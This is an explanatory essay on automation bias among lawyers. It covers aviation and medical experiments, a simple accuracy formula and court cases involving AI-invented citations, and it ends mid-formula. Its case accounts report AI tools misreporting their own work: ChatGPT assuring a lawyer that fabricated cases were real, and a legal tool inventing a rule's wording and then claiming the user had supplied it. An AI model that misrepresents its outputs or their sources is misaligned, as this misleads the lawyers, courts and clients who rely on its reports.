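# Automation bias among lawyers, and the case for legal AI that offers options rather than answers

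## What automation bias is, and why lawyers may be prone to it

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's advice over one's own checking or over contrary evidence. Psychologists first studied it in aircraft cockpits, and later in control rooms, hospitals and other places where a person supervises a system that is right most of the time. Law has recently become one of these places. Lawyers now use generative AI, software that writes text in answer to a request, to research the law, summarise documents and draft contracts and court papers, and judges have caught many of them citing cases that do not exist. One proposed response is for legal AI to offer several options instead of one finished answer. Whether that would help depends on what goes wrong when a person checks a machine's work, which researchers have studied for more than forty years.

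### Errors and reliance

An error of commission is acting on wrong machine advice, as when a lawyer copies a misstated holding from an AI draft into a brief. An error of omission is missing something because the machine did not point it out. For example, if the draft leaves out a binding appeal decision, a lawyer who reads only the draft never learns of it.

*From Process to Evidence* (Williams, 2026) explains why the difference matters in practice. A reader can check a wrong statement against its source, but nothing on the page marks an omission, so a lawyer can find one only by redoing the research that the tool should have saved. Williams, who works at a New York appellate court, cites a judge's complaint about "jurisdictional slippage", meaning AI-assisted filings that ignore the controlling decisions of the state's Appellate Division. Omissions were easier to assess with older software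 for sorting documents in litigation, because it worked on a fixed set of documents and lawyers could estimate what share of the relevant ones it had found. They can't make the same estimate for a draft, because there is no fixed set of arguments it might have made.

Over-reliance is accepting machine output that is wrong, as when an associate sends a client an AI summary that reverses the effect of a termination clause. Under-reliance is rejecting or ignoring output that is right, as when a partner strikes out a correct filing deadline because software produced it. A former law-firm insider writing for Fast Company Middle East saw both in one firm, where some lawyers ignored the AI tool and others followed it blindly.

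Appropriate reliance means judging a tool's output case by case, accepting it when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A lawyer who relies appropriately keeps a deadline the tool calculated correctly and rewrites a faulty summary. Someone who accepts every answer from a tool that is right 95 times in 100 will also be right 95 times in 100, but this is not appropriate reliance because they have not judged any of the answers.

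### Why people stop checking

The main psychological account comes from Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the experiments up to that date. Researchers had mostly treated automation bias separately from complacency, the poor monitoring of an automated system. Parasuraman and Manzey explain both mainly in terms of attention. People with several things to do attend to whatever seems to need it. A source that has been right many times seems to need little attention, so they look at it less often, or look without taking much in. Usually nothing bad follows, so this becomes a habit. When the system does fail, the only person who could notice is busy with something else.

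Parasuraman and Manzey found both complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and the bias affected teams as well as individuals. They also conclude that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. That is perhaps a little strong, since some training programmes have reduced one kind of error or the other, though without removing the bias. All this evidence predates generative AI, and applying it to a lawyer reading a brief is an inference.

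*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) had already described this problem in terms of job design. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about process plants and flight decks, where designers automate whatever they can and leave the operator an arbitrary set of remaining tasks, along with the duty to monitor the machine. People are poor monitors, and vigilance experiments had shown that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

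Bainbridge saw a problem of logic as well as the limits of attention. The company installs a computer because it makes certain decisions better than the operator does, and then asks the operator to judge whether it is making them well, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". The problem gets worse over time as operators become less skilled. People retrieve knowledge efficiently only if they use it often, and the operators of 1983 were drawing on years of manual control that their successors would never have. Deskilling is the current word for losing a skill, or failing to acquire it, because a machine does the work. The most reliable systems may therefore need the greatest investment in training people. Baxter, Rooksby, Wang and colleagues (2012), in *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, looked at three fields in which technology plays a critical role and found that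 the technology had become faster and more reliable, but that the ironies Bainbridge described remained.

Of Bainbridge's points, the half-hour limit probably applies least to law. A draft doesn't change while a lawyer reads it, and, as Williams points out, the lawyer can examine it before relying on it, an opportunity airline pilots often lack. The other points fit better. A lawyer who signs a certificate of review without having tested anything resembles the operator filling in the log, and a junior who has never researched a point unaided has little to compare the machine's research with.

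### Two meanings of "lazy lawyers"

News stories about invented citations often blame the lawyers' character. In *Hallucinations Here, Hallucinations There, Hallucinations Everywhere*, the lawyer and blogger Embry (2025) objects to headlines about "stupid, lazy lawyers". (A hallucination is invented information in AI output.) Calling the lawyers lazy implies that they knew to check and had the time, but did not bother. If that is right, punishment and reminders are the natural remedies.

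On another reading, even diligent people stop checking, because their vigilance lapses when what they check is usually fine. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* presents the sanctioned lawyers this way, as an example of a broader habit of trusting AI's work instead of checking it. Embry's own explanation is economic. Clients want lower bills and firms cannot always charge for time spent checking, so a lawyer may knowingly skip it.

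Mistakes caused by a lack of effort should cluster among careless lawyers and become rarer as sanctions mount, whereas lapses of attention should also affect careful and experienced lawyers, even after a warning. Court records are poor evidence for telling the two causes apart, because they show who was caught but seldom how that person worked. In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, which Williams recounts, a lawyer filed hallucinated material despite a written firm policy requiring independent verification of AI output, and either cause could explain it. Research on other occupations suggests that attention is at least a large part of the problem. Still, filing ten citations without opening any of them is arguably much more than a lapse of attention.

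### What in legal work raises or lowers the risk

Complacency appears when tasks compete for attention, as they usually do for a lawyer with a dozen open matters. AI may add to the time pressure. A column on workload for Thomson Reuters describes a loop in which faster work raises expectations of speed, and speed increases reliance on AI.

Fluent text poses a different hazard. In a human draft, clumsy writing often accompanies weak research, so a supervising lawyer can treat it as a rough sign that the research needs checking. A language model writes smoothly whether or not it has the law right. *AI Counsel*, an article in the Association of Corporate Counsel's magazine, ACC Docket, warns in-house lawyers that a confident tone and impressive-looking results can lull them into complacency. Tom Martin, in an April 2026 column for Thomson Reuters, describes a "First Draft Trap", in which the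 lawyer gets an answer before properly formulating the question, then polishes the answer instead of scrutinising it. Psychologists would recognise this as anchoring, the tendency for the first answer a person sees to influence their later judgment.

Feedback in law is also slow and patchy. A lawyer who misses an authority may hear about it months later from an opponent, or never, if the case settles. Even prompt feedback can mislead, because AI models change continually and, as Williams notes, may not perform stably even under one version name. This weakens the popular advice that lawyers should treat AI like a junior colleague. A partner learns over the years where a particular junior tends to make mistakes, and those tendencies rarely change suddenly.

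A firm that wants to keep the time AI saves also has to check its output less. Williams describes a "verification-value paradox", in which verifying the output takes up the hours saved and the net gain is often negligible.

Some features of the profession work against automation bias. Lawyers train to attack arguments, and in litigation an opponent has every reason to find their mistakes. Lawyers also sign their filings and answer for them personally, and at least one laboratory experiment found less automation bias among people who had to account for their performance or the accuracy of their decisions. But these protections are uneven. An opponent usually finds a mistake after filing, which protects the court more than the lawyer, and has no reason to mention a good argument the lawyer missed. Opponents never see most advice letters. The threat of liability is also strongest for errors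 that anyone can see, so it gives lawyers more reason to verify citations than to look for what is missing.

### How many lawyers use AI, and how many depend on it

LexisNexis, which sells legal research and AI tools, surveyed 543 UK legal professionals in mid-2026 for *Scaling up*. It found that 94% used AI, 74% at least once a week and 34% daily, most often for legal research (69%) and summarising documents (62%). In the company's August 2025 survey for *The AI culture clash*, 61% of more than 700 respondents used generative AI for work, up from 46%. The questions may not match exactly, because the older figure covers generative AI and the newer one covers AI tools in general.

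American figures are lower. Surveys that Williams cites found that 26% of legal professionals used generative AI in 2025, up from 14% a year before, and that organisation-wide use was roughly 40% in 2026. Of 112 federal judges who answered another survey, more than 60% reported using at least one AI tool, and 30% used AI for legal research.

Far fewer lawyers depend on AI than use it. One in ten of the British respondents told LexisNexis that they now depend on AI to do their jobs. The figure was 15% in large firms, 13% in in-house teams and 6% at the Bar, the branch of the profession that specialises in courtroom advocacy. Barristers also use AI less, 52% of them weekly against 78% of lawyers in large firms, so their daily contact with opponents may not be the reason fewer of them depend on it.

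None of this measures over-reliance, because a lawyer who depends on AI may still check every line, while one who uses it once a month may check nothing. Concern about AI doesn't show that lawyers are checking its output, either. The share of respondents concerned about inaccurate output rose from 57% at the start of 2024 to 83%, and 52% feared becoming too reliant, while use kept growing. Williams, following earlier research on automation, separates trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour; people can distrust a tool and still act on what it produces.

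The strongest warning about lawyers' dependence on AI is also the least well supported. It comes from a report by Positive Group, a behavioural consultancy that worked with researchers from Harvard Business School and elsewhere and interviewed 16 senior leaders of commercial law firms in September and October 2025. According to IDM's *Law Firms Risk 'Cognitive Surrender' to AI*, the report warns that dependence on machines is impairing professional judgment, above all among junior lawyers. The leaders were describing other people's habits, so the interviews are good evidence of what they fear but weak evidence of how AI affects lawyers' judgment. The proposed remedy, retraining how lawyers think, is also close to what a behavioural consultancy sells.

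### A simple measure of whether checking helps

A short formula shows what one would need to know. Suppose the AI is right with probability *a*. When it is right, the person wrongly overrides it with probability *f*. When it is wrong, the person catches the error with probability *c*, and having caught it puts the correct answer in its place with probability *r*. The accuracy of person and machine together is then

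*a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*cr*

The first term counts the right answers that the person keeps, and the second counts the wrong answers that the person fixes. Over-reliance is how often the person misses a wrong answer (1 − *c*), and under-reliance is how often they reject a right one (*f*). Williams proposes measuring appropriate reliance by the same two rates: how often people accept correct output (1 − *f*) and how often they catch incorrect output (*c*).

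Take an AI that is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who spoils 2% of its right answers and catches half of its wrong ones, and a repair rate of 80%. Joint accuracy is 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.922, a little over two points better than accepting everything. Other values of *c* and *f* give these results, with *a* at 0.90 and *r* at 0.8 throughout:

| Wrong answers caught (*c*) | *f* = 0 | *f* = 0.02 | *f* = 0.05 | *f* = 0.10 |
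|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.908 | 0.890 | 0.863 | 0.818 |
| 50% | 0.940 | 0.922 | 0.895 | 0.850 |
| 90% | 0.972 | 0.954 | 0.927 | 0.882 |

Any figure below 0.900 means that checking reduced accuracy. Checking raises accuracy only when (1 − *a*)*cr* is greater than *af*, so at *a* = 0.90 a reviewer who catches half the errors can spoil at most about 4.4% of the right answers before checking does harm. That limit falls as the tool improves. At *a* = 0.99 it is 0.4%, and the reviewer with *f* at 2% lowers accuracy from 0.990 to 0.974. Checking is more likely to help with a weak tool. Williams cites studies of an earlier generation of commercial legal research tools that found incorrect or unsupported answers in 17–33% of cases. At *a* = 0.75, the same reviewer raises accuracy to 0.835.

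Automation bias matters here because the share of errors the reviewer catches, *c*, is unlikely to stay the same when the tool's accuracy, *a*, changes. Suppose the tool improves from 0.90 to 0.95, and the reviewer, made complacent by its record, now catches 10% of errors instead of half. Joint accuracy rises from 0.922 to 0.935, but the tool alone would score 0.95.

Lawyers care about more than accuracy, and the formula counts every mistake the same. An invented case in a filed brief can do far more harm than a needless rewrite that weakens a sound paragraph. With *a* at 0.99 and the same reviewer, checking does more good than harm once missing a machine's mistake is about five times as harmful as spoiling a right answer, a threshold that court filings seem to meet easily. The formula also assumes one correct answer, though many legal questions have several defensible ones, and it leaves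 out how well the lawyer would have done alone. Errors of omission need a separate and presumably lower value of *c*. Estimating *c* requires knowing in advance which of the machine's answers are wrong, which a simulator can provide but ordinary practice seldom does.

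## Pilots and doctors given wrong advice by a machine

Most of the evidence for automation bias comes from experiments in which researchers plant mistakes in a machine's advice and measure how often people catch them. Some of these experiments include a comparison group that works without the machine and others do not, which affects how much of the error can be attributed to the advice.

### The simulated flight task

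Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had an automated aid with people who had none. Eighty undergraduates used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. They had to press a button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point. For half of them, a computer also announced these events and recommended a response. The experimenters told this half that the computer was not completely reliable, but that the gauges and map were always right.

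Out of 100 events, the computer failed to announce six, and on six others it recommended something that the gauges or the map contradicted. According to Skitka's *Automation*, a final report to NASA on this and later experiments, students with the computer missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Those with the computer also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong recommendations (65%), and only one student followed none. There is no comparison figure for these errors of commission because students without the computer received no recommendations.

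Over all 100 events, the aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses and the unaided students 83.68. The abstract of the published article states that the unaided students outperformed the others, but this was true only of the twelve events the computer did not handle correctly. Compared with the unaided students, the aided students responded correctly to about eleven more of the other 88 events and about six fewer of these twelve. The computer alone would have been right 88 times, so the aided students averaged less than one correct response more than the computer, despite having accurate instruments on the same screen.

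The students did this even though they underestimated the computer. On average, they thought its announcements and recommendations were about 82% reliable, when the true figure for each was 94%. The more often students thought it gave bad recommendations, the fewer errors of both kinds they made. Students who felt it had relieved them of responsibility made more errors.

### Trained pilots and two-person crews

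Professional pilots have also acted on a machine's wrong advice, not only undergraduates earning course credit, who have little at stake and no flying experience. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which pilots saw a false message announcing an engine fire. Nearly all of them shut down an engine, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand that five other indicators of a fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, they said that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

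In *Automation Bias* (1998), Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that pilots in simulated computerised cockpits were likely to "remember" cues that had never appeared. This is a problem for any system that relies on people to report how they checked, because a lawyer who certifies having verified a draft may sincerely believe it and be wrong.

The same study tested accountability, which the legal profession relies on heavily. Telling pilots that they would have to answer for their performance did not significantly change it. Pilots who already felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this is only a correlation, and careful people may be more likely to feel accountable. A signature on a filing imposes accountability from outside, like the kind that didn't help the pilots.

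In another experiment in Skitka's report, 144 students did the flight task either alone or as a pilot and co-pilot who were both responsible for monitoring. The pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the individuals. Telling people that they must verify every recommendation had no significant effect, and neither did adding the word "Verify" to each message. Teaching them about automation bias and its two kinds of error reduced errors of commission to 2.59 out of six, compared with 3.84 after the ordinary instructions, but did not change errors of omission. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick later published the crew experiment with the same conclusions.

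A law firm in which an associate checks an AI draft and a partner checks the associate resembles a two-person crew. The comparison is unfair to the partner in one respect, because the co-pilots were doing multiplication problems while they watched the screen. A partner who reads the draft without knowing what the associate thought of it might well catch more. But many partners probably read it late and assume somebody has already checked it.

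### How often wrong advice changes a doctor's mind

In medicine, decision-support software suggests diagnoses or prescriptions, or interprets tests. Kate Goddard, Abdul Roudsari and Jeremy Wyatt reviewed the research in 2012. Goddard's doctoral thesis, *Automation bias and prescribing decision support* (2012), describes the review's underlying search of 74 studies in medicine, aviation and other fields.

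The most direct way to measure automation bias is to record a doctor's answer before and after the advice and count how often a right answer becomes a wrong one. In the four studies that allowed this count, it happened in 6–11% of cases. The advice usually did more good than harm. In one of the four, the correct diagnosis appeared only after the advice in 12% of cases and only before it in 6%. In another, correct answers rose from 29% to 50%, although answers changed from right to wrong in 7% of cases.

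These percentages understate how persuasive wrong advice is, because they count all cases, including the many in which the advice was right. In Goddard's own experiment, 26 British general practitioners wrote prescriptions for 20 simulated patients each, before and after seeing advice that was wrong 30% of the time. Their accuracy rose from 50.4% to 58.3%, but they switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 5.2% of all cases. If all those switches followed wrong advice, they occurred in about 17% of the cases with wrong advice. The doctors were right at first only about half the time, so they would have abandoned roughly a third of their correct answers in those cases.

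Some people who agree with a machine's wrong advice would have erred without it, so counting all of them as misled overstates the machine's effect. Goddard pooled four medical studies that had a control group without the software. Doctors and nurses given wrong advice erred in 231 of 427 cases (54%), and those without it erred in 172 of 407 (42%). Wrong advice raised the risk of error by 26% (95% confidence interval 11–44%). Most of the people who agreed with the wrong advice would apparently have erred anyway, because the cases were hard.

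Trust in the system and low confidence in one's own answer both made people more likely to follow the advice. The findings on experience are mixed. Several studies in the review found more automation bias among people with little experience of the task, but these people sometimes gained the most from the software. In Goddard's experiment, doctors with less clinical experience changed their answers more often, but they did not switch from right to wrong more often, and there were few such switches. One study found that people monitored an automated system less well as they grew familiar with it.

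### Radiologists and wrong AI ratings

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), directly examined the role of experience. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard set of categories that helps doctors decide what to do next. Beside each image, the researchers showed a rating that they had chosen themselves but presented as an AI system's. The first ten ratings were correct, and twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

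| Experience | Readers | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Correct overall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderate | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

The most experienced readers had more than 15 years' experience on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). They resisted wrong suggestions about twice as often as the novices, but were still wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong, and there were only five of them. Someone who copied every suggestion would have scored 70%, better than the two less experienced groups and about the same as the most experienced one. Under-reliance contributed to this, since all three groups chose a different rating about a fifth of the time when the suggestion was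 right.

The experiment is weaker than it looks from these numbers. Every reading came with a suggestion, so nobody knows how many of the twelve misleading cases the radiologists would have rated correctly without one. Goddard's pooled studies show how large the correction for such unaided errors can be. Sánchez's critical review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that the readings had no consequences for patients.

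Sánchez also describes a small eye-tracking study in which ten readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 sets of breast images with and without AI prompts. Working unaided, the median reader found 71% of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, compared with 39% when using the AI. This is a steep rise in errors of omission, although the researchers had deliberately included many AI mistakes in the test.

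In actual screening, a Swedish trial that randomised about 106,000 women found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without, and AI support cut the reading workload by 44%. So people can be badly misled by a system's wrong suggestions and still do better with it than without it, provided it is seldom wrong.

### Doctors given flawed language-model advice

Language models give advice in prose, with reasons, which is closer to what a lawyer receives than a mammogram rating chosen from a short list. Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences and colleagues have run two randomised trials of such advice. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), they recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each doctor had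 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations or ignore them. The researchers gave half of the doctors unaltered recommendations, and gave the other half recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

Three physicians scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group they were marking. The doctors given flawed advice scored 73.3% and the others 84.9%, an adjusted difference of 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3–19.7). If the errors lowered scores only in the three cases that contained them, the drop in those cases was about twice as large.

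As Sánchez points out, the trial had no untrained group, so it shows that the training did not prevent the harm, but not whether the training reduced it. It also had no group without AI, so it doesn't show that flawed advice is worse than none. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, Goh and colleagues did compare doctors with and without AI, but they didn't plant errors. Fifty doctors took part. Those using GPT-4 and conventional resources had a median score of 76%, and those using conventional resources alone had a median of 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. One explanation that Goh and colleagues suggest, but did not test, is that the doctors dismissed correct suggestions that went against their first impression.

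Expertise may affect how much people gain from a machine's advice, as well as how much they lose. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* (2025), less experienced physicians did better when they saw a language model's candidate diagnoses, but specialists did not improve. Biased output markedly reduced the gains.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tested a remedy on 72 AI-trained physicians. The recommendations again contained errors in three of six cases, but the study used the newer ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, for each case, an accuracy score with a traffic light. The researchers derived this score by averaging scores from three language models from different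 families. The second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4–13.9). Telling people which recommendations to check seems to work better than telling them to be careful. But doctors could also over-rely on the traffic light, and a green light on a wrong recommendation could make them more likely to accept it.

### When correcting takes effort

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) examined how having to fix an error affects people's willingness to report it. They had 2,784 online workers in the United States check greenhouse-gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from tables in company reports. Each person saw ten tables, and the researchers scored the last seven, four of which came with a wrong figure. Some participants only had to mark a figure as incorrect, while the rest also had to enter the right one.

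People who had to supply the right figure made fewer corrections and missed more errors. They also made fewer needless changes to correct figures, and their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, though this difference disappeared in statistical models that accounted for participants' characteristics. The extra effort apparently discouraged bad corrections about as much as good ones, so the experiment does not prove that effort makes checking less accurate. But a lawyer who rejects a paragraph of an AI draft nearly always has to write another, and where missing an error is worse than making a needless edit, becoming more likely to accept the draft is harmful even if overall accuracy stays the same.

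A bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants had no clear effect, and participants' attitudes mattered more. Among the 1,230 who had answered a survey a week earlier, those who liked AI and automation missed more errors and were less accurate, while sceptics made more corrections, including some to figures that needed none.

Participants' success in catching errors depended heavily on the kind of error. They caught 82% of the errors that looked like misspelt or invented numbers, about 77% of those in which the figure came from the wrong year or category, and 31% of those that required understanding the rules about which emissions count. The participants were online workers without specialist knowledge, and lawyers would presumably do better on legal rules. But the same pattern could plausibly appear in a law office, where a reviewer might notice a wrong date in a citation but miss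 that a real case does not support the argument.

### What carries over to law

Some of what these experiments measured may have little to do with machines. Sánchez cites one in which wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review* recounts three studies by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc in which people were no more likely to follow a numerical prediction from an algorithm than one from a human expert. In one of the studies, the participants were civil servants, and they were less likely to follow the algorithm. A fair test for lawyers would therefore compare an AI memo with an equally wrong memo from a colleague. If lawyers accept both equally often, the problem is how they take advice in general, and AI makes it worse mainly by supplying far more advice.

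Experience should help lawyers, but only in the field where they have it. A tax partner who asks an AI tool about employment law is in roughly the same position as the inexperienced radiologist, with the added risk that colleagues don't see the partner as a novice.

Planted errors are also common in these experiments. The computer in the flight task failed on 12% of events, the advice was wrong 30% of the time for Goddard's general practitioners and Dratsch's radiologists, and half of the cases in Qazi's trials were flawed. The error rates Williams cites for older legal research tools make these figures less artificial for legal work. But real errors should become rarer as tools improve, and *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, an experiment with medical students, states that highly accurate automation is known to increase automation bias. The laboratory figures could therefore overstate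 the total harm while understating how often users miss a given error.

A harder problem is that the experiments need a right answer. Researchers can establish whether a gauge is in the red zone or what a scan shows. They can do the same for some legal questions, such as whether a case exists or when a limitation period ends. But they can't for others, such as whether a court would find a clause unreasonable, so no one can count how often a lawyer wrongly agrees with the machine about them. Qazi's marking scheme could partly solve this, since experienced lawyers could score the reasoning in a memo without agreeing on its conclusion. Sánchez suggests that AI helps more where checking is easy, as when a radiologist inspects a marked region, than where checking an answer takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. If this hypothesis is right, judgments about strategy or likely outcomes are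 harder for lawyers to check than citations.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026) distinguishes people who follow a machine without consulting readily available evidence against it from people who follow it despite knowing of that evidence, and likens the first failure to negligence. A lawyer who never opens the cited case belongs in the first group. A rule that lawyers must open every case would address that failure, but would do less for a lawyer who reads the passage and still sees support for the AI's proposition. The prescribing study reports earlier findings that participants made errors even after accessing enough information to see that the automation was wrong.

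## Invented case citations in court filings

Unlike the experiments, court filings contain mistakes that nobody planted. An invented citation refers to a case, or sometimes a statute or rule, that does not exist or does not contain the words attributed to it. When a judge notices one, the lawyers usually have to explain how it got there. They would rather look careless than dishonest, so their accounts of what they believed call for some caution, and a transcript of what they typed at the time is better evidence.

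### Asking the chatbot whether its cases were real

*Mata v. Avianca* (2023) made the problem famous. A passenger had sued the airline in New York over a knee injury from a serving cart, and Steven Schwartz, one of the passenger's lawyers, used ChatGPT to look for helpful cases. According to Judge P. Kevin Castel's sanctions opinion, six of the decisions in the resulting brief did not exist, and Schwartz had thought ChatGPT was a kind of search engine that could not make cases up. He also asked it whether the cases were real, and got the reply that they were and that Westlaw and LexisNexis, the main commercial databases of case law, contained them.

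The question was reasonable for someone with that belief, but ChatGPT generated the reassurance the same way it had generated the cases, so the answer added no evidence. Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief without checking the cases. After the airline's lawyers reported that they could not find the cases, Castel ordered copies, and Schwartz and LoDuca filed excerpts that ChatGPT had also written. Castel fined them and their firm $5,000 and said matters would have looked quite different if they had admitted the problem when the airline first raised it.

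### Five warnings before a letter to the court

By 2026 an AI tool could invent a legal authority and attach a warning to check it. In *Anthony Malcolm Cork & Anor v Mark Smith*, the insolvency judge Mullen (2026) quoted at length from a lawyer's 59-page conversation with such a tool. The lawyer worked for Pinsent Masons, a large British firm, which had applied to transfer an insolvency practitioner's cases to a successor. The firm's draft order also released the practitioner from liability as a liquidator. On 20 March 2026 the judge asked what power the court had to grant that release. Nobody opposes applications of this kind, so only the judge was likely to test the answer.

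A recently qualified associate asked the question of a tool the firm was piloting. The tool first suggested rule 12.39 of the Insolvency Rules, which is about inspecting court files. The associate then asked about rule 12.37, the one the firm had applied under, and the reply was that the rule's fifth paragraph expressly covered release, when it is actually about who may apply. Asked for the exact words, the tool produced a convincing passage in the style of a statutory rule, along with advice to check the wording on the government's legislation website.

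The associate emailed the passage to Samantha Poulton, a senior associate, without mentioning AI, and called the court's question "a strange query". Poulton had once looked for such a power herself without success, and thought the associate had found something she had missed. On 30 March the associate had the tool draft a letter to the court. Steven Cottee, the partner in charge, accepted the passage as accurate and replied at 1.10pm that the letter looked good to go. Poulton approved it an hour later after a cursory look, because Cottee had already checked it.

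At 2.27pm the associate asked the tool again what the rule said. Over the next 15 minutes, the tool urged the associate four more times to verify the text. It tried to retrieve the rule and failed. When the associate asked where the quotation came from, the tool replied that the associate had supplied it, although the tool had generated it ten days earlier. The associate then described the passage as more of a paraphrase. At 2.42pm the tool set out two numbered options: look up the rule and quote it exactly, or remove the quotation marks and present the passage as a paraphrase. It strongly recommended the first, which would take a few minutes. At 2.51pm the associate sent the letter to the court without the quotation marks, but with the passage still in italics after the words "which provides as follows".

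The warnings were explicit, but they understated the problem. The first came with an assurance that the tool had described the substance of the rule correctly, and the later ones were about exact wording and possible amendments. A lawyer who took them literally would have expected slightly different wording on the website, not an unrelated rule. Four of the five warnings also came after both supervisors had approved the letter, when any discrepancy would have meant going back to them. Either point may have influenced the associate, but this is a guess because the associate gave no statement to the court.

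When the judge wrote that the quoted words did not exist, the tool first placed them in another paragraph of the same rule. The associate then pasted in the full text of the rule. The tool's next output was correct: the words were not in the rule, and the honest response was to admit this. The associate instead asked for a reason the firm had cited the rule, and later pasted in Poulton's messages, in which she assumed that the passage was based on some real research. The firm's second letter called the passage a "summary conclusion" from several provisions. Mullen concluded that both letters were misleading. The judge thought the associate's conduct suggested a lack of care more than dishonesty, but left that question to the solicitors' regulator.

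### A check the lawyer thought the software had made

In August 2026 a law firm representing the American insurer State Farm admitted that its pretrial motions cited nonexistent cases and quotations, as Capriel (2026) reported in *State Farm Attys Admit Filing Motions Full Of AI Hallucinations*. A homeowner was suing State Farm after fire and water damage. According to the Los Angeles news site LAist, the homeowner's lawyer, Eric Khodadian, presented the errors at a court conference on 7 August. Jacquelene Robinson, one of State Farm's lawyers, then reviewed the firm's work and found seven nonexistent cases across eight filings. She also found real decisions cited under the wrong names, and quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions.

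Robinson had used Irys, a product made for legal work. According to Brinsa's blog post on the case, *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers*, Robinson explained that she mistakenly believed Irys was connected to the firm's Westlaw subscription and checked citations itself. On this account, she did not knowingly leave the citations unchecked. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658* reports that she also admitted failing to verify some of the citations, which may mean that she checked others.

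Brinsa looked up the current Irys documentation, which describes a case search that runs on a different database, CourtListener, and a separate citation checker. As Brinsa acknowledges, this does not establish which features Robinson had at the time. But it shows how a lawyer could know that chatbots invent cases and still be wrong about what a particular product does.

### Unchecked AI material on both sides

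In *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a dispute over a lawyer's fees, both sides cited invented cases. In its *Order to Show Cause* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Mississippi told four lawyers to bring copies of six cases it could not find, four from the city's briefs and two from the plaintiff's. None of the lawyers knew their own filings cited invented cases until the order arrived, so neither side can have alerted the other.

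Kathleen Wilson, a solo practitioner, had drafted the plaintiff's brief with an AI program called First Drafts. According to the court's *Sanctions Order* (2026), she said at a hearing in January that she had not known AI could invent cases. Judge Sharion Aycock did not believe her, because so many courts had already dealt with similar incidents. By then she knew of the risk, yet two months after the hearing she filed two documents in a bankruptcy case that again cited nonexistent cases and statutes, and she admitted that she had not verified them.

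The city's briefs came from Kathryn Williams, a partner in a Texas firm who had used its in-house research software. Mississippi Free Press' *AI Hallucinations Prompt Mississippi Judge to Boot All Lawyers From Case* (2026) reports that the firm had adopted the software about 90 days before the court's order. Williams first told the court that the software was designed only for Texas, and later that it also covered Mississippi. Aycock found that she had known it was not designed to produce Mississippi case law and had used it anyway, against a firm policy requiring lawyers to verify its output.

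Each of these out-of-state lawyers worked with a Mississippi lawyer who did not use AI and did not know that the out-of-state lawyer had. All three briefs carried a local lawyer's electronic signature, but neither local lawyer had reviewed what was filed. Aycock removed all four lawyers from the case and barred the two who had drafted the briefs from the district's courts for two years. ABA Journal's *Federal judge removes 4 plaintiffs and defense attorneys over AI errors* reports that she fined Wilson $3,500, the Texas partner $2,500 and the local lawyers $1,000 each. She also warned of the risk of "serving as a rubberstamp".

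### What the incident counts leave out

Damien Charlotin, a data scientist and lecturer in Paris, keeps a database of court decisions about AI-invented material. Goodman reported in the Law Society Gazette that it held 1,598 cases on 9 June 2026, including 1,115 from the United States and 59 from the United Kingdom. Williams, the New York court researcher, gives an undated figure of more than 2,293, presumably from later in the year.

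Neither number is an error rate. The number of recorded cases is roughly

*N* × *u* × *h* × *d*

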